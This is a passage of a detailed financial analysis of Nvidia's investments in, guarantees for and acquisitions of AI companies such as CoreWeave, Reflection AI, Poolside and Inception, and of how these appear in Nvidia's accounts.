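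Suppose a cloud company borrows $4 billion for a data centre at 8% interest and repays it over five years, at about $1 billion a year. Its tenants pay $1.5 billion a year, and running the site costs $300 million a year. Then a tenant that rents 40% of the capacity for $600 million a year goes bankrupt. Nvidia has promised to pay for unsold capacity at a slightly lower price, so it pays $500 million a year for that 40%.

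| Millions of dollars a year | All capacity rented | Tenant lost, no guarantee | Tenant lost, with guarantee | With guarantee, half of the empty capacity rented again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from tenants | 1,500 | 900 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Payment from Nvidia | 0 | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Running costs | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Debt payment | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left over | 200 | −400 | 100 | 150 |

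Without the guarantee, the company is $400 million short and will default unless it finds another tenant or more money. With it, the company can pay its lenders and have $100 million left. Nvidia pays half as much if a new tenant takes half of the empty capacity at the old price. But if market rents fall below the guaranteed price, the company would earn more by leaving the capacity to Nvidia than by finding a new tenant, so Nvidia needs a rule like the one in CoreWeave's contract that other customers come first.

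Nvidia also gets computing in return for its $500 million. If it needed that computing for its own research and would have paid $300 million for it elsewhere, its real loss is $200 million. In a glut, Nvidia might have no use for the computing.

Lenders can accept less interest because the guarantee removes most of their expected loss. With it, losing the tenant leads to a default only if Nvidia doesn't pay either. Suppose that without it, lenders see a 10% chance each year that the company defaults and expect to lose 40% of their money in a default. Their expected loss would be 4% a year, so they would charge about 12% interest instead of 8%, and the yearly payment on the same loan would rise to $1.11 billion. Lenders could seize the chips after a default, but tenants are most likely to fail in a glut, when used chips sell for little.

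CoreWeave's borrowing offers some evidence of this effect. According to LongPort's summary of a call with analysts in late 2025, one of CoreWeave's loans cost nine percentage points less than before. CoreWeave partly credited contracts that oblige customers to pay whatever happens. Those promises came from customers, so the loan shows that lenders reward guaranteed payments, but not how much they value Nvidia's guarantee.

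### How the risk differs from owning shares

Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January. By mid-November the share price was $56.60, according to InTickers' *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Stock Analysis*, which made Nvidia's purchase worth about $1.3 billion. If CoreWeave collapsed, Nvidia would lose that $1.3 billion too, but its shares would not oblige it to pay anything more.

A guarantor pays nothing at first but must pay when demand falls. In the example, Nvidia would owe $500 million a year after one bankruptcy and $1.25 billion a year if every tenant left, or $6.25 billion over five years. It would gain nothing extra if the cloud company did well, unless it had negotiated a share of the revenue.

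A glut would also reduce Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shares in cloud companies at once, and several of those companies might call on their guarantees in the same year. CoreWeave's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" in August, according to Intrator, so Nvidia probably owes little or nothing under the 2025 order at present.

### CoreWeave's results and debt

CoreWeave is growing very fast and losing money, mainly because of interest.

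| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Net interest expense | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $626 million | $709 million |
| Contracted revenue not yet billed | $104.2 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 36% | 30% |
| All customers with 10% or more | 72% (three customers) | 54% (two customers) |

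CoreWeave's interest expense for the latest quarter, reported in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), was 23% of revenue. Without it, CoreWeave would have made a small profit. At an average interest rate of 8% to 10%, that expense implies debt of about $34 billion to $42 billion. The true figure may well be higher, because companies usually count interest on unfinished data centres as a construction cost.

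CoreWeave also plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, almost three times the revenue it expects. It had a cash shortfall of $7.5 billion in the September quarter alone, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. Customers paid $2.1 billion in advance, more than the company's operating cash flow.

The customer shares come from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). The largest customer accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in the September quarter of 2025. CoreWeave identifies customers only by letters, which can refer to different companies in different filings, so the figures don't show whether that customer cut its spending. If it had kept paying the same amount, growth in revenue from other customers would still have reduced its share to 25%.

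By spring 2026 ten customers had each committed to spend at least $1 billion with CoreWeave, according to AllMind's *CRWV Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. Meta alone committed about $21 billion in March under contracts that run to 2032, according to a CoreWeave filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Contracts like these have made CoreWeave less dependent on any one customer. But losing its largest customer would still cost it about $4.4 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate, more than four times the yearly average of Nvidia's $6.3 billion order.

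The order has also become smaller relative to CoreWeave's business. Its average yearly value was about 17% of CoreWeave's annualised revenue when Nvidia signed it, and is about 7% of the revenue CoreWeave expects for 2026. That amount would cover less than a third of CoreWeave's current interest bill.

Nvidia's support hasn't reassured every investor. CoreWeave's shares had lost more than 40% of their value in the month before the November results, and yields on some of its bonds had passed 16%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said new debt would be tied to particular contracts. Intrator expects most of the capital for 2027 to come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. He could mean that Nvidia would buy shares, accept later payment for chips or give further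 guarantees. Any of these would make CoreWeave more dependent on Nvidia for money as well as chips.

### Guarantees for other companies

Nvidia has made similar promises to others, on a much larger scale. *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’* (Dina, 2026) reports that The Information counted up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments for new data centres in Nvidia's filings up to the July quarter, and more than $7 billion of investments in AI cloud companies. The commitments include promises to buy computing capacity and to pay landlords if tenants default. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for AI cloud companies.

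The $164.5 billion total also covers other large customers and probably includes the $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus. If so, about $60 billion remains for everyone else, including CoreWeave. The total equals about two and a half quarters of Nvidia's recent profit. Nvidia could probably afford to pay it over many years, though in a glut it would be paying out of much lower profits.

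Reports disagree about what the Ohio guarantee covers. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, wrote that it protects the value of the data centres rather than OpenAI's rent. That is narrower than the promise described earlier, to cover missed rent and power payments. The two could cost Nvidia similar amounts if OpenAI stopped paying and nobody else wanted the site, because that is when the site would be worth least.

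In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, intended to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for AI computing. Nvidia may support the equipment's residual value (what it is still worth later) "for up to 25%", according to Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026). If that means a quarter of the money raised and every project uses the support, Nvidia would take on another $125 billion of risk. Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) says the partnerships show that there is a limit to how much of the boom Nvidia will finance alone.

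Kress also said in November that Nvidia's guarantee for a project like the Ohio campus takes effect only once the project's financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). This protects Nvidia from paying for a site that nobody builds. Lenders can still consider the guarantee when setting interest rates, as long as they know it will begin once their loan is in place.

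Nvidia may be less strict about buying shares. Firmus, an Australian AI cloud company that Nvidia already part-owns, called off its stock market listing in October after failing to win over global investors at a valuation of about $30 billion. The investment chief of a large Australian pension fund said Firmus had a compelling story but not "a compelling valuation". Nvidia was then in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more, The Information reported. If Nvidia invests when others refuse, its investment is weaker evidence that a cloud company is sound, and Nvidia takes on more of the risk that those investors turned down.

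## Nvidia's stake in Reflection AI and its takeover talks

Reflection AI is probably the closest parallel to Thinking Machines among the companies Nvidia has backed. It is an American developer of open-weight models, founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou. The Financial Times reported that by October 2026 Nvidia had invested $800 million in Reflection and was considering buying the whole company.

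### Rounds and computing contracts

Early in 2025, investors valued Reflection at $545 million. That September it was trying to raise about $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $4.5 billion to $5.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $5.5 billion valuation as AI runs hot* (2025). In October 2025 Nvidia led a $2 billion round at a valuation of $8 billion (Riley, *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*, 2026). By March 2026 Reflection was in talks to raise another $2.5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Poddar's *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25B in massive funding showdown* (2026). That was 46 times its valuation a year earlier, and the company had not yet released an open-weight model.

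It isn't clear that anyone paid the $25 billion price. Laskin talked about the round on CNBC in April. Riley writes that he described it as closed, but Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) reports that he said the company was still raising the money.

Nvidia's percentage stake isn't public either. If Nvidia paid the whole $800 million in the October 2025 round, and $8 billion was the post-money valuation, it bought 10%. At the later round's post-money valuation of $27.5 billion, the same sum would have bought only 2.9%. Its stake is probably between the two, though Nvidia also owned some shares before October 2025, when they were much cheaper. The $2.5 billion Nvidia may invest in Thinking Machines is about three times as much, but the 5.6% it would buy might not be a larger share.

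Reflection has agreed to spend up to about nine times as much on Nvidia's hardware as Nvidia has invested in the company. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX up to $6.3 billion, or $150 million a month through 2029, for GB300 systems at the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. In July it signed a $1 billion contract with the cloud company Nebius for Nvidia's newest chips, according to *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (Constantin, 2026).

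Reflection's October 2025 and spring 2026 rounds would have raised at most $4.5 billion. So even if both closed in full, the company will need more money, which gives it a good reason to talk to Nvidia.

### Beam, the first open-weight model

Reflection presented its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October. News of the takeover talks came out between those dates. EconoTimes' *Reflection AI Makes Beam Weights Available for Download to Developers* (2026) puts Beam at 501.3 billion parameters, with 23.4 billion active for each token. The active share, 4.7%, is close to that of the first Inkling model. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Reflection also published its recipes for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

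Reflection AI bills itself as America's answer to Chinese open models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*). Its target for its first open-weight model, Beam, was GLM-5.2, an earlier version of one of the Chinese models that Tinker offers (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

Reflection advertises Beam's low cost per finished task, since the model is supposed to need far fewer tokens than others of its size. A model priced at $2 per million tokens that uses 50,000 tokens costs 10 cents per task, while one priced at $1 that uses 150,000 costs 15 cents. Thinking Machines took the opposite approach with Inkling 2 Small, which uses many tokens at a very low price. Marshall (2026) noted in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Beam is weaker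 than the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, based on each developer's published scores.

### The talks of October 2026

On 10 October, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) lists the forms a deal could take. Nvidia could buy the company outright, increase its stake or supply more chips. It could also hire Reflection's staff and license its technology without buying the company, which is known as an acqui-hire.

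A separate source told Bloomberg that Nvidia was discussing a further investment or an offer of computing power, and that the two sides had not agreed terms. As Constantin describes it, this account doesn't mention a purchase. The evidence for a takeover comes only from the Financial Times, so it is weaker than the evidence for more support from Nvidia. Reflection declined to comment, and Nvidia did not immediately respond.

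The Financial Times wrote that an agreement was possible within weeks but that the talks might collapse. Eight weeks later, it is not known whether either has happened. On 30 November, a post on a minor investment blog, *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026), still described the talks as early, but its information all came from the October reports.

Nvidia's change of chief executive may have slowed the talks. Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang resigned from the post in November, and an interim successor might hesitate over a purchase that could cost more than $25 billion. A larger investment or a chip supply deal would be easier to approve, and the two companies could agree on either without announcing it immediately.

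### How hiring and licensing can replace a merger

Large purchases of shares or assets require a filing with the US competition authorities and a waiting period, and the Thinking Machines round might too. The authorities can demand more documents, which often adds many months, and can sue to block the purchase.

Hiring people doesn't count as buying assets. A non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license the same technology to others, generally doesn't count either, though an exclusive licence can. A company can therefore get most of what it wants from a start-up, the researchers and the right to use their work, without the filing or the wait.

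Nvidia's deal with Poolside, a start-up that develops AI models, shows how the parts fit together:

1. Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Poolside's software for developing models.
2. More than 100 Poolside engineers receive offers to work at Nvidia on Nemotron, its own family of open-weight models.
3. Nvidia invests $1 billion in Poolside at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, which buys about 7.7% of the company.
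4. Poolside passes the $6 billion on to its investors, so they receive cash much as they would in a sale.

Poolside's three founders are staying, and the company told investors in a letter that the deal was not an acquisition or an acqui-hire, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*. That is accurate about ownership, since Nvidia will hold only a small stake. But Nvidia is also offering jobs to more than 100 engineers and paying $6 billion to license their software, which gives it much of what a buyer would get.

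Gear Live notes that Nvidia used a similar structure with the chip start-ups Groq and Enfabrica. Nvidia's recent purchase of Hugging Face was an ordinary acquisition.

| Company | Reported price | Form of the deal | Merger review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enfabrica | $900 million | Licence and hiring | None |
| Groq | $20 billion | Licence and hiring | None beforehand, but the Justice Department is now investigating |
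| Poolside | $6 billion for the licence, $1 billion for shares | Licence, hiring and a small stake | None |
| Hugging Face | $11.9 billion, plus up to $1 billion in shares for staff | Purchase | Required |

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in early September 2026 and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Hugging Face can keep running its site during those four to ten months, but a model developer waiting that long could lose its best researchers to rivals, and its models would be out of date by the time the deal closed.

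The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia designed the Groq deal to escape review, The New York Times reported in September. An Nvidia spokesman told the paper that the deal showed "the American system working as designed". With that investigation open, Nvidia would take a greater legal risk by using the same structure for Reflection than it took with Groq in December 2025.

A hiring deal would also leave Reflection with its SpaceX contract, which a buyer of the whole company would take on. Reflection would still owe $1.8 billion a year for computing, with few researchers left to use it. Unless Reflection has the right to end the contract early, Nvidia would have to take over the capacity or pay a licence fee large enough to cover the contract.

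### The talks to buy Inception

In November The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million* reported that Nvidia was also in advanced talks to buy Inception, a two-year-old Californian start-up, for at least $500 million. It cited three people with knowledge of the discussions. Nvidia would also pay bonuses if the new employees met certain targets, according to 星島日報's *英偉達洽談至少5億收購Inception* (2026).

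Most language models write one token at a time. Inception builds diffusion models, which first produce a rough, almost random draft of the whole answer and then refine it in several passes. Since each pass works on many tokens at once, the model can finish a long answer much sooner. Inception says on its website that its Mercury models have five to seven times the throughput of conventional models and cost up to 70% less per task.

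Three professors from Stanford, UCLA and Cornell founded Inception, and all three would probably join Nvidia, according to IT之家's *消息称英伟达将豪掷逾5亿美元，收购“比ChatGPT更快的AI”公司Inception* (2026). Nvidia wants the company's technology and staff for Nemotron.

Neither company had commented when the story appeared, and no outcome was known by early December. The purchase still looks likely. Talks began before Huang left and continued under his successor, and 星島日報 reported almost no sign that Nvidia would pull out. Microsoft had earlier shown interest in a similar deal, which gives Nvidia a reason to move quickly. The price is also trivial for Nvidia, at about 17 hours of profit at its latest quarterly rate. A purchase of this size must be filed with the competition authorities, so a few weeks of silence are only weak evidence that the deal has stalled.

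### Why Nvidia might want open-weight developers to succeed

Outside observers most often cite chip demand as the reason for Nvidia's investments. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, wrote in August 2026 that Nvidia's stakes in AI companies could become useful for more than "simply guaranteeing demand for its chips". He took that purpose for granted and added that the stakes might be worth a lot of money one day.

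Nvidia has good reason to want more customers, because hyperscalers bring in more than half of its data-centre revenue and some of them design their own AI chips. A young lab can't afford to design its own. If the lab publishes its model's weights, other companies also need chips to run and adapt the model, and many will rent or buy Nvidia's.

However, a lab's spending can overstate the new demand for chips. SpaceX had probably bought many of the chips at Colossus 2 before it rented capacity to Reflection. Nvidia gains from the $6.3 billion contract mainly if the rent lets SpaceX buy more chips than it otherwise would.

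This first reason applies strongly to Thinking Machines. All its known computing contracts involve Nvidia's chips, and its planned gigawatt would be a much larger order than anything Reflection has announced.

The second reason is Chinese competition. According to Constantin, the Trump administration hopes that Reflection will rival cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Nvidia showed its own interest most clearly when it agreed to buy Hugging Face and warned that government restrictions on open-source AI and on models of Chinese origin could harm the business. Marshall notes that many American companies already use Chinese open models because they cost less. If Washington restricted those models and there were no good American open models, some of these companies would presumably switch to closed models, including Google's, which run largely on Google's own chips. A strong American open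 model would keep more of that work on Nvidia's hardware.

Thinking Machines is only a partial fit here. Inkling 2 Small gives American companies an alternative to Chinese models, and its index score should put it ahead of Beam. But Tinker earns money by training Chinese models, including the Kimi and GLM models at the top of its price list. A restriction on Chinese models that helped Inkling could lose Tinker some of its highest-priced work.

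The third reason is Nvidia's own models, which could make it a partner or a rival. Nvidia offers Nemotron to companies and governments as an alternative to closed AI, and its users include Palantir and the consulting firm Booz Allen, 星島日報 reports. The newspaper puts Nvidia's spending on Nemotron at tens of billions of dollars, including billions on acquiring technology and researchers. Free models are what economists call a complement to chips, because lowering the price of models raises demand for chips. Nvidia can therefore give Nemotron away and earn the money back on hardware. For the same reason, it gains when Reflection or Thinking Machines gives away a good model.

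Those two companies don't sell chips, so they need customers to pay for their models or for related products and services. Nemotron, which Nvidia funds, competes for some of the same customers. Poolside told its investors that, on its own, it would have needed more Nvidia hardware than it could get. Many of its engineers will now leave for the Nemotron team if they accept Nvidia's offers. Nvidia may therefore welcome the success of small open-weight labs, but it can also benefit when they struggle, because it sells the chips they lack and can afford to hire their staff.

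Tinker suits Nvidia's plans for Nemotron better than Inkling does, because customers can use Tinker to train Nemotron models, whereas Inkling is an alternative to them. Nvidia would be paying about $2.5 billion to support that alternative, which would make little sense if its main aim were for Nemotron to beat competing models. Chip sales and the value of the shares therefore seem more plausible motives.

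There are no known reports that Nvidia wants to buy Thinking Machines. A purchase at $40 billion would cost more than three times as much as Hugging Face and would face the same kind of review. Because Murati controls the board, Nvidia would need her agreement for a purchase or a licence. It could make job offers without her agreement, which is how Meta and OpenAI have already hired several of her co-founders.

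## How customer investments appear in Nvidia's accounts

At the end of July 2026, Nvidia held $47.9 billion of shares in private companies, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier, according to the quarterly report it filed in August (*Form 10-Q*, 2026). Only some of these companies buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also held $47.7 billion of shares in listed companies and $3.3 billion of stakes in infrastructure financiers, which fund data centres. These holdings totalled $98.9 billion, or 31% of Nvidia's assets, up from 19% in January.

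Nvidia's investments in other companies had reached $109.7 billion by 25 October, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026), though that total may cover slightly different items. Osmonbekov reported that Nvidia had spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months, almost as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own. The $2.5 billion under discussion for Thinking Machines would be about 4% of that $58.1 billion.

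Most of this growth appears only in unaudited quarterly accounts. Nvidia's latest audited annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), runs to 25 January 2026, when the private stakes stood at $22.3 billion.

### How Nvidia values a private stake

US accounting rules make most investors revalue listed shares at their market price every quarter. Private shares usually have no market price, so an investor with a small stake can record them at what it paid. The investor must change that value when the private company sells the same or similar shares to somebody at a different price. It must also write the shares down if the company gets into trouble and they are worth less than their recorded value. Either change immediately affects the investor's profit, even if it has sold no shares.

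Shares sold in a new funding round rarely carry exactly the same rights as those earlier investors own. Their buyers may, for instance, be repaid first if the company is sold at a low price. Nvidia says it considers such rights when it values its stakes in private companies, as well as how long it expects to wait before it can sell.

Suppose Nvidia paid $500 million for 4% of Thinking Machines when the company was worth about $12 billion. If a new round closed at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, those shares would be worth about $1.6 billion, and Nvidia could record a gain of roughly $1.1 billion before tax. Nvidia would have helped set that price by supplying half the money in the new round. The rules allow this as long as the sale is genuine and between willing parties.

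OpenAI's November round could have a much larger effect. At that round's valuation, Nvidia's $30 billion of OpenAI shares may have gained as much as $14 billion, if Nvidia has paid for all of them. The first money from the round arrived after Nvidia's October quarter ended, so any gain would appear in results for the quarter ending in January 2027.

By July, Nvidia had recorded $9.1 billion of gains on the private stakes it then held and only $250 million of losses. This may reflect how well AI companies have done, but the accounting method also tends to show gains sooner than losses. Investors get a new price each time a start-up raises money, which successful start-ups do often. A struggling one may go years without a funding round, leaving its investors to judge when to write down their shares. In the October quarter, Nvidia recorded a $1 billion loss on its private stakes, according to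 Osmonbekov, four times the losses it had accumulated by July. It isn't public which companies caused the loss.

When a private company lists its shares, Nvidia starts to value its stake at the market price. Mainly for this reason, it moved about $12.3 billion of shares out of the private category in the July quarter. When Anthropic listed in November, the same should have happened to Nvidia's stake in it. But Nvidia couldn't yet sell at least $36.9 billion of its listed shares because of short-term lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell before a certain date. Under accounting rules, these agreements generally don't affect the value of a share.

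### What the gains do to reported profit

Gains on shares Nvidia owns have made its net income a poor guide to how its chip business is doing. The table combines figures from the July filing, Nvidia's November results and Osmonbekov.

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | February to April | May to July | August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income (profit from the business itself) | 53.5 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
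| Net gains on shares | 15.9 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Net income (after tax) | 58.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 |

Operating income grew by 45% between the first and last of these quarters, but net income grew by only 12%, mainly because the gains on shares shrank. In the six months to July, those gains made up about 17% of Nvidia's profit before tax. More than half of them, $12.5 billion, were unrealised gains on listed shares, which could disappear if share prices fell.

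### Promises that hardly appear on the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. Most of Nvidia's promises to its customers appear only in the notes to its financial statements, because Nvidia doesn't owe the money yet or may never have to pay it.

| Form of support, July 2026 | Amount | How it appears in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Investments already made | $98.9 billion | Assets |
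| Promised investments | $25 billion | Mostly in the notes |
| Promises to rent capacity from AI cloud companies | $36 billion | In the notes |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass to others | $20 billion | In the notes |
| Guarantees of AI cloud companies' leases | $3.5 billion | A derivative of insignificant value |
| Guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus, signed in August | $105 billion | In the notes |

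The promises total $189.5 billion, almost twice the investments already made. The last four rows add up to the $164.5 billion that The Information counted, so its figure includes the Ohio guarantee.

Nvidia expected to pay $18 billion of the promised investments by the end of January 2027. The recipients are AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

Nvidia's guarantees of cloud companies' leases can be large but have a tiny recorded value, because Nvidia records them at fair value, which is roughly what it would have to pay someone else to take them over. If there were a 1% chance of Nvidia having to pay the whole $3.5 billion, and it could expect to recover half, the expected loss would be only $17.5 million. The cloud companies have also put $712 million in escrow, which reduces the risk further. But the fair value depends on an estimate of how likely the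 customers are to default, and that estimate could change quickly in a glut. For a guarantee the size of the Ohio one, each percentage point of expected loss equals about $1 billion.

In the spring of 2026, Kress questioned how Nvidia chose the borrowers it supported and how it valued the guarantees, according to reports summarised in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026). She told analysts in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective in our support". However, the board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, and he may be less cautious.

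The guarantees had grown to $118 billion by October, so those other than Ohio had risen from $3.5 billion to $13 billion in three months. The commitments to AI cloud companies fell from $36 billion to $32 billion, if Kress's figure covers the same agreements as the July figure. Such a fall would be a good sign, because these commitments shrink when other customers take the capacity.

### When a payment to a customer reduces revenue

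If a company sells a machine for $100 and gives the buyer $10 back, its revenue is $90. Under US accounting rules, a seller must generally deduct other payments to its customer from revenue in the same way, unless it gets something distinct in return, meaning something it could sensibly have bought without making the sale.

Shares in the customer normally pass that test, because an investor that sells no chips can buy them too. But if the seller pays $2.5 billion for shares worth $2 billion, it has to treat the extra $500 million as a discount on its products and deduct it from revenue. If it can't reasonably estimate what the shares are worth, it has to deduct the whole payment.

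If a company negotiates a sale and a share purchase as a package, or if the price of one depends on the other, its accountants have to consider the two contracts together, so that the company can't hide a discount in the share price. But if the shares are worth what the company paid, there is no discount to deduct. Even Nvidia's 2025 plan to invest in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into service might not have led to a deduction, since Nvidia would have bought shares at OpenAI's current valuation each time.

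The best evidence of a fair price is an outside investor paying the same price for the same shares, as the public did with Anthropic and Accel would with Thinking Machines. If Nvidia bought all the shares itself, its accountants would find it much harder to show that the price included no discount.

AMD's one-cent warrants for OpenAI are treated differently from Nvidia's investments. AMD gets no shares in return, so it has to deduct the value of the warrants from its revenue as OpenAI buys the chips.

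The rule also applies when Nvidia buys services from a customer. In the earlier example of a capacity guarantee, Nvidia paid a cloud company $500 million for computing that was worth only $300 million to Nvidia. If the market price were also $300 million, Nvidia would subtract the other $200 million from its chip revenue.

The rule is harder to apply to an AI lab that rents its computing. The lab is a customer of a cloud company, which is Nvidia's customer. The rule also covers payments to anyone who buys the seller's products from the seller's customer, but it isn't clear that renting time on a chip counts as buying the chip. Accountants could reasonably disagree about whether an overpriced investment in such a lab should reduce Nvidia's revenue.

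Nvidia disclosed one arrangement in which share rights did seem to come with obligations for Nvidia. In the July quarter it received warrants in listed companies it didn't name, which were worth $824 million at the end of July. Nvidia put off recording most of the benefit, which suggests that it received the warrants in exchange for something it had yet to provide. The notes to its July accounts mention no case in which it deducted part of a share purchase from revenue.

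### A $2.5 billion example

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the October quarter. If Nvidia invested $2.5 billion in a customer that spent it all on Nvidia systems, at that margin the systems would cost $630 million to make and Nvidia would earn a gross profit of $1.87 billion.

Nvidia pays $2.5 billion for the shares, gets $2.5 billion back for the systems and spends $630 million making them. Its cash falls by $630 million, and it holds shares recorded at $2.5 billion. The first column of the table shows this result, and the next three show less favourable ones. The third column uses the earlier example in which Thinking Machines was really worth $30 billion and Nvidia overpaid by $556 million.

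| Billions of dollars | Shares keep their value | Shares become worthless | Overpayment deducted from revenue | Whole payment deducted from revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.94 | 0 |
| Cost of the systems | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Gross profit | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.31 | −0.63 |
| Loss on the shares | 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit before tax and other costs | 1.87 | −0.63 | 1.31 | −0.63 |
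| Change in cash | −0.63 | −0.63 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Recorded value of the shares | 2.50 | 0 | 1.94 | 0 |

The change in cash is the same in every column. If the shares become worthless, Nvidia will in effect have given away systems that cost it $630 million to make, whichever accounting treatment it used.

The treatment does change what investors see and when. Without a deduction, Nvidia reports the full value of the sale immediately. If the customer fails three years later, the $2.5 billion loss appears among gains and losses on shares, outside operating income, and the revenue already reported doesn't change. With a full deduction, Nvidia would report no revenue and a gross loss when it made the sale. If the shares later proved valuable, it would record a gain on them then. An investor who values Nvidia by its revenue growth would therefore think much better of the deal without the deduction.

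Nvidia expects a lower gross margin, of 71% to 72%, in the quarter ending in January, according to secwatch.observer. At that margin, the gross profit in the first column would fall to about $1.8 billion, making the deal slightly less attractive.

### What the filings leave out

The filings don't list Nvidia's private stakes individually, so outsiders can't tell what Nvidia paid for its shares in Thinking Machines, how it values them now, or whether the $25 billion of promised investments included more money for Thinking Machines.

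Nvidia's accounts also don't show how much it sells to the companies it part-owns. US rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. One direct customer provided 16% of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter. A customer that spent $2.5 billion in the October quarter would have provided about 2%, so the accounts wouldn't need to mention it.

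A list of Nvidia's direct customers would leave out much of the computing that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from cloud companies. Nvidia sorts revenue by where the direct customer is headquartered, so a sale to a Taiwanese server maker counts as Taiwanese revenue even if an American lab ends up using the chips.

Nvidia would have to disclose more if it had significant influence over a customer. US rules generally presume such influence when an investor holds 20% or more of the voting shares. The investor may then have to report its sales to the company and include a share of the company's profits or losses in its own. None of Nvidia's known stakes in AI developers is close to 20%. But the rules also list other signs of influence, including a board seat, large sales between the two companies and dependence on the investor's technology. At least the last of these applies to Thinking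 Machines, since all its known computing contracts involve Nvidia chips. Nvidia could probably still argue that it lacks significant influence, because Murati controls the board's major decisions.

Nvidia also supports some customers by giving them longer to pay, but outsiders can see only the total owed. It normally expects payment soon after delivery, but gives some customers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year. At the end of July customers owed it $63.1 billion, equal to about 60 days of revenue, up from 51 days in January. Longer credit may explain part of the rise, but Nvidia may also have delivered more systems near the end of the quarter. A young lab without a credit rating wouldn't qualify for these terms, but the cloud company it rents from might.

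The totals give a rough upper estimate of how much invested money could have come back as sales. Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to October was $293.6 billion. If companies had spent all of the $58.1 billion Nvidia paid for shares on its products in the same months, those sales would have made up 20% of revenue. The true share must be lower, because some of the money bought shares from other investors or went to companies that don't buy many chips. But the estimate leaves out sales that Nvidia's guarantees made possible by helping customers borrow.

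The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, is investigating Nvidia's accounting, Reuters reported in November. It can demand records that outsiders lack. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Its precise focus isn't public, and it may have little to do with investments in customers. Estrada notes that Nvidia's accounting for sales in Singapore has also come under scrutiny.

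## What the deals share, where they differ, and whether the demand is circular

Nvidia's support for the five customers ranges from simple share purchases to a guarantee that could cost it $105 billion. The last column shows what Nvidia paid or promised to pay for shares, except for CoreWeave's, which are listed at their market value in mid-November.

| Customer | Form of support | Amount | Agreed purchases | When Nvidia pays | Other funders | Most Nvidia could lose |
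|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Shares | About $2.5 billion, unconfirmed | At least 1 gigawatt of Vera Rubin, price not public | Not reported | Accel and others | $2.5 billion |
| OpenAI | Shares; a guarantee | $30 billion; up to $105 billion | 5 gigawatts; a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio | At closing or in instalments; after a default | Amazon, SoftBank and others | $135 billion |
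| Anthropic | Shares | $10 billion, plus up to $10 billion pledged in 2025 | At least $47.2 billion of Azure services | At the public offering; on undisclosed conditions | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the public | $20 billion |
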